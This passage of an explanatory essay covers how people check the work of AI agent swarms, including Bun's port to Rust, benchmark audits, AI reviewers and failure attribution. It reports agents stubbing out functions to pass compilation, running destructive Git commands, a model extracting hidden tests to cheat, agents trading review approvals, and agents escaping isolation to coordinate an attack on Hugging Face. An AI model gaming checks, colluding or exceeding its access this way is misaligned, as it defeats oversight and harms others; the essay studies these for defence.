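Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. At full scale, about 64 agents worked at once. Within two minutes, some had run Git commands that could hide or erase other agents' changes, so Sumner banned those commands.

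None of the first full translation worked. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. The agents had been told to make the code compile, and some took this too literally, replacing faulty functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long justification.

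The next check, running the test suite, was stricter. Two days after the first full run on the test servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six versions of Windows, macOS and Linux that Bun supports. Sumner reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed that the tests were really running.

Even so, users and developers later found 19 new bugs. One came from a line that carries out a step and checks its result. The step always runs in Zig, but the Rust translation leaves the whole line out of the version that users receive. This broke automatic page updates in some web projects. Another came from a placeholder value that reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some projects exceeded.

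The developers have since added *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds Bun many unusual inputs and checks for failures. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes. Sumner also reports that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times used 609 megabytes of memory with the Rust version, compared with 6,745 with the Zig version.

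Everyday use gives further evidence because users try many inputs that no test covers. Anthropic has shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found its version number in his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change, although users may not notice or report every fault.

### Was there a standard before the agents began?

| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
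|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | About 64 |
| Length of the run | Two weeks | About a week | 11 days |
| Code written | 100,000 lines | Over a million lines | About a million lines |
| Standard available beforehand | Compiler test suites and GCC | Written specifications and sample screenshots | A complete test suite and the Zig version |
| State when first published | Builds many programs, with help from GCC | Critic could not compile it | Already in use inside Claude Code |

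The projects with a clearer standard to check against produced more usable programs. Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC, and Sumner's had to reproduce an existing program. Cursor's agents had detailed specifications of how browsers should behave, but each agent had to interpret the text. They could also compare their pages with screenshots, but only for the pages someone had chosen. Willison calls existing browser test suites the "cheat code" for such a project.

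Three projects can't show how much of the difference came from the standard. Bun's agents ran on a newer model and had a finished design to copy, while Cursor's agents had to invent one. Sumner also watched the Bun run closely. Cursor was mainly studying how agents coordinate and never meant to produce a browser for everyday use. Still, agents left functions empty in Bun and claimed success early at Cursor, which shows what they may do when no test reveals the problem.

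### When agents attack the tests

An agent can also look for a way to pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), which tests AI models, encountered this in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*. This is how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 programming tasks.

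METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed information about the hidden tests by hiding code in an early submission. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

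| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

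The test measured a single model, but cheating is a larger problem for a swarm that makes many attempts and keeps whatever passes. If 1% of attempts solve a task honestly and 2% pass by cheating, two thirds of the accepted answers are cheats. On a harder task, where only 0.1% succeed honestly and 2% still pass by cheating, the share rises to 95%. Accepted answers to the hardest tasks would therefore most need another check.

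### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers have widely used to compare models. OpenAI published it in 2024 after experienced engineers had removed problems with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

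In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called *get_annotation*, although the task never mentioned that name, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't requested. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others. The remaining faults in the audited problems varied.

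The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failure. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

Some models passed the faulty tests because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required an option name that the model recalled from a project's release notes. A model that programmed better but had fewer of the answers in its training data could have scored lower.

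OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it also. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the benchmark's tests are too lenient and accept incomplete solutions. Engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review led by AI agents found it in only 4.1%. In a swarm, overly strict tests mostly waste work, but lenient tests let in wrong code that other agents then build on.

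### Hidden tests, comparisons and proofs

One safeguard is to keep some tests hidden until the agents have finished. If a program passes 99% of the visible tests but only 80% of similar hidden ones, the agents have probably fitted it to the tests they could see. The hidden tests should run on a separate machine that the agents can't reach, since GPT-5.6 Sol gained access to hidden material. Repeated use also makes the hidden tests less reliable. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing them, and a swarm submits a thousand wrong programs, about ten will pass. Running the hidden tests once, on the final version, avoids this.

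Differential testing can produce far more tests than people could write, because the reference program supplies every expected result. Sumner's team could run the Zig and Rust versions of Bun on millions of generated inputs and investigate each difference. But this works only where a trusted reference exists, and it can't reveal a bug that both programs share. The agents that ported Bun copied at least one such bug from the Zig code. Some differences are improvements, so someone has to decide which version is right. Fuzzing needs no reference if it looks only for crashes, but it then misses wrong answers that don't cause a crash.

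*Formal verification* goes further by proving that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Rust's compiler does a limited form of this by ruling out certain memory errors. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked *unsafe*, where the compiler can't give that full guarantee, often because the blocks connect to code in other languages. A full proof also covers what the program does. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler that predates language-model agents, proved that it preserves a program's meaning when translating it. No number of passing tests could establish this for the compiler that Carlini's agents wrote.

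The specification can be wrong, just as the statement of a theorem can. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but a specification for a browser would have to cover page layout, fonts, scripts and network failures.

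## Checking by other AI agents

Swarms often use other agents to review work that test suites and proof assistants cannot check, such as policy reports and scientific explanations. The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) tried this for policy analysis, which needs research, drafting, fact-checking and review. Defra's *Agent swarms* explains that a single agent does these jobs one after another and cannot cross-check its own work. The department's proof of concept gave each agent a distinct role under a central orchestrator and required a person to approve the result.

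An AI reviewer's verdict is another model's judgment and may be wrong, so its value depends on what evidence the reviewer had and how often the reviewer accepts wrong answers.

### Scoring, repeating, refuting and debating

Suppose an agent reports that a city's new bus lanes cut journey times by 12%. The simplest way for a second agent to review the report is to score it against a list of criteria, such as whether every figure has a source and whether the conclusion follows from the data. This takes little compute, and it works for reports that no two agents would word the same way. But if the first agent used the wrong column of the data and described its method neatly, a reviewer that reads only the report may still give it a high score.

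A second agent can catch that mistake by working out its own figure from the data and the question, without seeing the report. If it gets a different figure, such as 4%, at least one agent is wrong. This takes about as much work as the original analysis, and agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two agents running on the same model may both pick the wrong column.

A developer can also tell the reviewer to refute the report. The reviewer then assumes that the 12% is wrong and looks for the reason. It might find that roadworks slowed the buses in the month before the lanes opened, so journeys would have become faster anyway. Doubleword's *Agent Swarm* describes a design in which an "adversarial verifier" challenges each finding. The company used this design to audit 512 files of its own code with 5.6 million tokens, compared with a projected 300 million for one agent with a long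 context. These figures measure token use and don't show how many of the findings were right.

An agent told to find a fault will usually find one. If it objects to every report, its objections don't distinguish faulty reports from sound ones, so developers need to test it on both.

In a debate, one agent defends the report, another attacks it, and a judge, either a model or a person, decides between them. This spares the judge from checking everything. If the report depends on 50 claims, the attacker picks the weakest, perhaps the choice of comparison month, and the judge examines only that one. This works if the attacker can find the flaw and explain it, and if the judge doesn't simply side with the better speaker.

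### Why a 1% error rate is too high

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a reviewer accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Among 100,000 attempts, 100 are right and 99,900 are wrong. The reviewer accepts all 100 right answers and 999 wrong ones, so 100 of the 1,099 accepted answers, or about 9%, are right.

More generally, if a share *p* of the attempts is right, and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then

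share of accepted answers that are right = (*p* × *a*) / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

| False-acceptance rate, *f* | Wrong answers accepted out of 99,900 | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |

If the same reviewer checks an author who is right half the time (*p* = 0.5, *f* = 1%), 99% of the accepted answers are right. So a reviewer that works well for a single agent on ordinary tasks can be nearly useless for a swarm that makes thousands of attempts at a hard problem.

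It is also difficult to show that a reviewer's false-acceptance rate is as low as 0.01%. If a reviewer rejects all *n* wrong answers in a trial, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. To demonstrate a rate below 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 answers known to be wrong, and the reviewer would have to reject every one. Those answers would also have to resemble the swarm's own mistakes.

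Adding a second reviewer looks like an easier way to get there. If each accepts 1% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both accept only 1% of 1%, which is 0.01%. If their errors have a correlation *r*, the share of wrong answers that both accept is

*f*² + *r* × *f* × (1 − *f*)

| Error correlation, *r* | Wrong answers both reviewers accept | Share of accepted answers that are right |
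|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 0.21% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 17% |
| 1 | 1% | 9% |

With *r* = 0.2, the second reviewer accepts about a fifth of the wrong answers that the first accepted, instead of one in a hundred. Two reviewers as strongly correlated as the nine AI judges in the section on combining answers would raise the share of right answers from 9% to only about 18%. A second reviewer also rejects some right answers that the first accepted. If each reviewer independently accepts 90% of right answers, only 81% pass both reviews, which matters when right answers are so rare.

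### Scores that keep a reviewer's doubts

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, try to get more information out of each review. An ordinary AI judge scores each attempt with a whole number, and often gives right and wrong attempts the same score. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, this happened in 27% of comparisons.

Before a model prints a score, it calculates a probability for every possible score. An ordinary judge prints the most likely one and discards the rest. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, and gives another attempt 90% and 10%. An ordinary judge prints 5 for both. LLM-as-a-Verifier averages the scores by their probabilities, which gives 4.6 and 4.9 and breaks the tie. With *C* criteria and *K* repeated evaluations, an attempt's final score is

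*R* = 1/(*C* × *K*) × Σ (probability of each score × its value)

where the sum runs over all criteria, repetitions and possible scores. The researchers used a scale of 20 levels. For programming tasks they split "is this correct?" into three criteria: whether the attempt meets all the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. The reviewer reads the full record of what the agent did, not just its final answer.

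To measure accuracy, the researchers took pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, and counted how often the reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the successful one higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A finer scale, from 1 level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 evaluations instead of one | 74.7% | 77.5% |
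| Three criteria together instead of the best one alone | 76.4% | 78.3% |

Each row comes from a separate experiment, so the gains can't be added together. Like averaging a crowd's estimates, repeating an evaluation reduces random variation but not bias. Kwok and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of more repetitions to biases that recur on harder examples. A single evaluation with averaged scores was about as accurate as 16 evaluations by an ordinary judge.

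One of their examples also shows a drawback. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The other agent created a new database and never compared the outputs on the real one. The reviewer noticed this difference but described it as minor. In 100 repeated reviews, an ordinary judge preferred the successful attempt 12 times and declared a tie in the other 88. Averaging over 20 levels put the successful attempt ahead 77 times and the failed one ahead 23 times.

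If a coin toss settled the ties, the ordinary judge would be right about 56 times, so the new method is clearly better when a program must pick one attempt. But the ordinary judge never preferred the wrong attempt. A swarm that can send doubtful cases to a person might therefore do better to treat a very small difference in scores as a tie.

Comparing every pair among 1,000 attempts would take 499,500 reviews. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number with a tournament. It first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels any bias the model has toward one position. It then compares every attempt with a few of the leaders and picks the one with the best average result. With five leaders, 1,000 attempts need about 6,000 comparisons.

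The researchers tested the full method in three fields. The figures for the first three benchmarks in the table show the share of tasks completed, first for an average single attempt and then for the attempt the reviewer selected. The figures for the robot videos show how often the reviewer correctly chose which of two robots had made more progress, first for an ordinary AI judge and then for the new method.

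| Task | Benchmark | Before | With LLM-as-a-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| Repairing software | SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Working with patient records | MedAgentBench | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Comparing robot videos | RoboRewardBench | 70.8% | 87.4% |

The result on robot videos is impressive because the method also beat models trained specifically for this job, the best of which scored 81.4%. The other gains are modest. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 tasks, so the improvement is three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the reviewer chose among attempts by three models, the best of which scored 76.8% alone, and this selection added seven tasks out of 500. OpenAI's audit found at least 82 faulty problems in that benchmark.

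A perfect reviewer choosing from the same attempts would have scored 92.1% on Terminal-Bench and 84.4% on SWE-bench. LLM-as-a-Verifier achieved 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench. In many of the remaining cases, the reviewer picked a wrong answer even though an agent had produced a right one.

These tests had only three to five attempts per task, most of them good. Picking the only right answer out of 1,000 is much harder. If the reviewer got each comparison right 78.3% of the time, the right answer would still lose to about 217 of the 999 wrong ones. The tournament also produces a winner when every attempt is wrong, so a swarm needs a separate rule for returning no answer.

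Kwok and colleagues suggest that developers could also watch the score during a long task to see whether an agent is making progress. They measured how steadily the score rose, with 1 meaning that it rose at every step. The average was 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of success, because scores also tend to rise in failed attempts.

### Debate when the judge knows less

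Debate has worked best when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the text, and a program marked the genuine quotations. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

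Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate again did better than having the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the text. When the judge had the same information, the results were mixed. A debate takes several times as much computation as a direct answer, so it is hard to justify in those cases.

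Pappu and colleagues' teams give further reason for caution because they compromised instead of deferring to their expert, although they had no separate judge. A judge that must choose one side can't compromise, but it can choose the more persuasive side instead of the right one. The genuine quotations in Khan and colleagues' experiment reduced that risk because the judge didn't have to trust the debaters to quote accurately.

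### Reviewers that run the experiment again

A reviewer gains even more if it can test the author's evidence itself. From August to November 2026, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on alphaXiv, a platform for research papers, and attached the code and data. One laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and reviewers. The Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) says that the reviewers reran the experiments on the original data and found errors they could not have seen by reading the manuscript.

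A manuscript may report that a program recognises 91% of images and be internally consistent, even though the program was tested on the same images it had learned from. Only someone with the code can discover this. The agents also found substantial errors in papers that people had already published, according to the researchers, and some publicly withdrew their own claims before a paper appeared.

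The project's comparison with human work is weaker evidence. Two AI judges scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human preprints without knowing which were which. The agents' papers averaged higher scores out of 10 for experimental rigour (9.02, against 7.00 for the human papers) and for how well the evidence supported the claims (9.32 against 7.23). Human papers scored slightly higher on novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04).

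Removing the authors' names doesn't remove their style, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. The agents may also have learned from AI reviewers what such reviewers rate highly. Researchers could test the judges by inserting errors, such as two swapped columns of data, into both sets of papers and counting how many the judges find. If a judge still gives a paper with swapped columns a high score for rigour, it is mostly grading the prose.

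### PyBot and the trade in approvals

Reviewers can also have a reason not to look for errors. In PyBot, an experiment that Hugging Face ran from 5 to 13 November 2026, agents merged more than 8,500 changes. Another agent had to approve each change, but some agents approved a partner's work in return for approval of their own.

A server can check that an approval exists and came from a different agent, but not whether the reviewer read the change or would have approved it without getting something in return. Traded approvals therefore satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose, which was to have a second agent look for mistakes. Trading approvals also raises the number of merged changes, so that number is a poor measure of PyBot's success.

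Even a small number of traded approvals can greatly weaken review. Suppose honest reviewers let through 5% of the faulty changes they check, but agents approve 10% of all faulty changes in trades, without checking them. Then 14.5% of faulty changes enter the project, almost three times the share under honest review alone. The true share could be higher, since agents whose work would fail an honest review have the most to gain from a trade.

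A server could make trading approvals harder by assigning reviewers at random. In a group of 100 agents, an author's partner would have only about a 1% chance of getting its change to review. The server could also slip in changes with known faults and count how many each reviewer approves, which would expose careless reviewers and give an estimate of the false-acceptance rate. Neither measure would stop all the agents from approving everything, but the planted faults would reveal that they were doing so.

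Safety rules for agents' plans run into the same difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce such rules. A simple rule might require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening the customer's account. Once someone has written this rule in a formal language, a program can check any plan against it or block a forbidden step while the agent is working.

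Mistakes often occur in writing the rule. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A program can enforce a wrong rule perfectly, much as Lean can verify a proof of a mistranslated theorem.

Blocking forbidden steps has a different weakness. In one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, the system stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe ways to continue. Another study, of household agents, reports that monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very low in certainty, since each depends on one or two studies in a narrow field. The figures may change a lot, but the agents in the transaction study, like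 PyBot's agents, satisfied a check on individual steps without achieving its purpose.

A rule that a server enforces applies every time, and agents can't bargain their way around it, but it covers only conditions that a program can test. An AI reviewer can judge whether a change is a good idea or whether ten permitted steps add up to a harmful plan, but it may be careless, mistaken or willing to trade its approval for something else. It therefore makes sense to have the server check everything it can, including who reviews what, and leave the rest to the reviewer.

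### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for AI review depends on the idea that checking an answer takes less skill or work than finding it. This is plainly true for some problems. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that the idea also holds to some extent for long tasks on a computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, usefully chose among attempts by GPT-5.5. Gemini had an advantage over GPT-5.5 because it could compare finished attempts side by side and see how each one ended.

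The advantage disappears when the error is an omission. If a report claims that no study has found side effects from a drug, a reviewer can confirm every reference and still not know whether the author missed a study. The reviewer has to repeat the search to find out. Likewise, confirming the references in the sub-agent's report would not reveal the conflicting Norwegian document it left out.

Many scientific claims are much harder to check than to produce. The agents in the brain study proposed their explanations in minutes, but laboratories may need months to test one of them. AI reviewers can notice that an explanation contradicts a known result or misreads a paper, but they can't carry out the experiment, no matter how many of them there are.

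Refuting a claim is often easier than confirming it, because one counterexample is enough. A rejection that comes with a counterexample also deserves more trust than an approval, because others can check it directly. If a reviewer supplies an input that makes a program crash, anyone can run that input to confirm the objection, just as an agent in the Fermat project could check the series that refuted its plan. If the reviewer approves the program, others have to rely on the reviewer's judgement or repeat the review.

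Developers can use this by requiring reviewers to support an objection with evidence that others can test, such as a failing input, a recalculated figure or the exact passage that contradicts the report. They could also require each approval to include a record of what the reviewer opened and ran. For the bus-lane report, the reviewer should get the journey data and the city's roadworks calendar, and calculate its own figure before reading the author's.

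## Tracing results and actions back to the agents behind them

An agent that recalculates the bus-lane figure may find that the report is wrong but not why. If 40 agents worked on the report, the mistake could have come from the one that downloaded the journey data, the one that chose the comparison month or the one that wrote the summary. *Failure attribution* means identifying which agent caused a wrong result and at which step.

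A developer may also want to know which agents contributed to a correct result, for example to stop paying for those that add nothing. If a swarm does harm, a person or organisation has to answer for it, because an agent can't pay compensation or appear in court. One agent may have caused an error and another done most of the useful work, but the company that ran them both is responsible for the outcome.

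### Finding the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can find the cause of a failure from the log. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer practical questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, whose logs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, has five agents designed by people and logs of up to 130 steps.

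Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and discussed those until they agreed.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, a binary search, it chose which half of the log contained the mistake and repeated this with the remaining half until one step was left. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the right answer to the original question.

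| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Even the best method for finding the step did little better than guessing. Reading the whole log helps a model compare the agents, but models often struggle to find one detail in a long text. A combined method used the whole log to identify the agent, then checked only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One logs, it found the right step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for reading every agent's steps, but it used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. On the longest logs, the three basic methods almost never found the exact step, which is discouraging for swarms with far longer logs.

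Naming the right agent is also less informative than it sounds. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent usually acts several times, so a model can name the right agent for the wrong reason.

The methods are unreliable on any single failure, but each method's totals across many failures could help a developer decide which agent to improve first. Across all the Magentic-One failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault.

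Scores had risen somewhat by October 2026. *DeFA* (2026) used the step-by-step method as a baseline, with three different models, on the same 184 failures. The models found the right agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the right step in 22% to 27%. With the same method in 2025, GPT-4o found the right step in 13% to 20% of cases when its results are pooled in the same way. The three models came within three steps of the right one about 60% of the time, but this is a lenient measure because about two thirds of the logs have ten steps or fewer.

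Developers have also trained models specifically to find the step that caused a failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one such model, AgenTracer, whose developers trained a small Qwen model on about 2,500 failures in which the responsible step was already known.

### When several agents could have prevented the error

Better models may not be enough, because a failure often has more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues call an error *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, assuming that the agents acted correctly from then on. If a run contains several, they blame the earliest.

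Suppose a sub-agent confuses micrograms with milligrams when it reports a fluoride limit, its reviewer approves the report, and the orchestrator copies the number into the answer. The answer would have been right if the sub-agent had used the correct unit, the reviewer had rejected the report, or the orchestrator had caught the mistake. All three errors are therefore decisive, and the rule attributes the failure to the sub-agent. That may not help the developer much. If sub-agents mix up units in 2% of their reports regardless of the prompt, the best repair is probably a reviewer that checks units.

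The rule also assumes that agents take turns, so that one error always comes first. In a swarm, two sub-agents can make separate mistakes at the same time, each enough to spoil the answer. Correcting only one still leaves the answer wrong, so neither mistake meets the rule's condition that correcting it turns failure into success.

Tracing a failure is also harder because a model may act differently each time it runs. A developer could rerun the task from the suspected step, 50 times with the error and 50 times without it. If 45 of the runs with the error fail and only 10 of the others do, the error raised the chance of failure from 20% to 90%. This is more informative than a yes or no on whether the error caused the failure, but testing a single step takes 100 runs.

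The benchmark Who&When Pro avoids much of this uncertainty by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. But planted errors may differ from the ones agents make by themselves, and *DeFA* notes that some of these runs still have several acceptable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore considers each failure from several perspectives. It also asks models to explain what went wrong and what the agent should have done, which is closer to what a developer needs to fix the problem.

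### Sharing credit for a right answer

Kimi's training avoided dividing credit among sub-agents by updating only the orchestrator, but a developer who wants to know which agents were worth running has to divide it. The simplest measure is *leave-one-out* credit, which is the group's score minus the score it would have had without the agent. If agents A and B each find the whole answer, removing just one of them doesn't change the score, so both get zero credit even though the group needed at least one of them.

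The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, solves this by treating the agents as if they joined the group one by one. Each agent gets credit for what it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order. Whichever of A and B joins first brings the answer and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

| What the agents found | Leave-one-out credit for A and B | Shapley value for A and B |
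|---|---|---|
| Each found the whole answer | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Each found one half, which is worthless without the other | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| A found the answer and B found nothing | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Each solved a separate problem worth ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Shapley values always add up to the group's total score, while leave-one-out credit can add up to less or more. The two measures agree in the last row, so there is little need for the more complicated Shapley values in a swarm with one gene per agent. Shapley values matter when agents duplicate or depend on each other's work.

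For a group of *n* agents, let *v*(*S*) be the score that a smaller group *S* would achieve. The Shapley value of agent *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of agents in it. The fraction is the chance that exactly the agents in *S* arrive before *i*.

The calculation needs a score for every possible group of agents. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, and 30 form more than a billion. A thousand agents form about 10³⁰¹, so nobody can calculate their exact values unless the scores follow a simple pattern. A developer can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but 100 orders of 1,000 agents still require about 100,000 scores. If an agent makes a difference in only one order in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that the sample will miss its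 contribution. If the developer measures ten teams of 100 instead of individual agents, there are only 1,024 groups to score.

Someone still has to find out what each smaller group of agents would have achieved. If the agents voted separately, a program can recount the stored votes, leaving out some agents' votes. If they read each other's notes, removing one agent changes what the others would have done, and the only way to find out how is to run the task again.

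Agents can also exploit a credit rule. Suppose B splits into two copies that each find the answer. Three agents now share the credit equally, so B's copies get two thirds instead of half. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that training agents on their individual contributions could encourage them to claim credit deceptively or hide their work so that others can't steal it. This is plausible, given that agents in PyBot traded approvals.

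### How sources disappear from summaries

Assigning blame or credit depends on *provenance*, the record of where each part of an answer came from and what the agents did to it. Summarising tends to remove this record. A sub-agent might write that a study of 40 patients suggests a drug may improve sleep, with a link to the study. The agent that merges 20 such reports shortens this to "evidence suggests that the drug improves sleep", and the orchestrator then writes that the drug improves sleep. If each of three rounds of summarising keeps the links for 90% of claims, only about 73% of claims still have a link at the end.

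Without the links, an orchestrator also can't tell when several reports repeat a single source, as when 50 agents copied a wrong figure from a shared database.

A better system gives each claim a short identifier that stays with it through every summary. The identifier points to a record of the source, the exact passage, any calculation and the agent that made the claim. The orchestrator can then read short reports and open the full record only when two claims conflict. A program can check that the passage appears in the source, but a careful reader must judge whether the passage supports the claim.

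The record also has to identify the agent reliably. A name is not enough, because another agent can use it. With a *digital signature*, an agent signs each message with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the message came from the holder of the secret key and hasn't been changed since. A trusted registry must also link the public key to the person or organisation that runs the agent, so that someone can answer for it. A signature makes it harder for the sender to deny having sent a message, but it doesn't show that the message is true.

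Logs need similar protection. The system should write them outside the machine the agent controls, and each entry can include a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one. If someone later changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard tracing becomes when agents create their own communication channels and some tamper with the records. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a security test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Some looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages in a shared software store.

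According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

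The investigators used tracing to check whether their data were complete. They first had about 285 transcripts, and when they picked 15 messages about the attack, they could find the author of only three. This suggested that most of the agents involved were missing from the data. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six to a likely author, but could not trace the remaining one.

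METR concludes that the agents in its final set wrote well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 with one failure is consistent with a share just under 95%, but it rules out a large missing group. Because many transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimate that they had only slightly more than 90% of the activity itself.

The investigators then worked out which agents had directed others. One agent had started the main message board by asking for help. A second agent, with the same task and a much larger budget, took over the first agent's research and began assigning work to others. While it was active, the second agent sent about 10% of all assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators chose at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it, either directly or through other agents. It was the most prominent agent on the board, but the main coordinators of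 the attack were other agents, so blaming it would have been a mistake.

To identify the agents' motives, the investigators had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score the test, or access to it | 97 |
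| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

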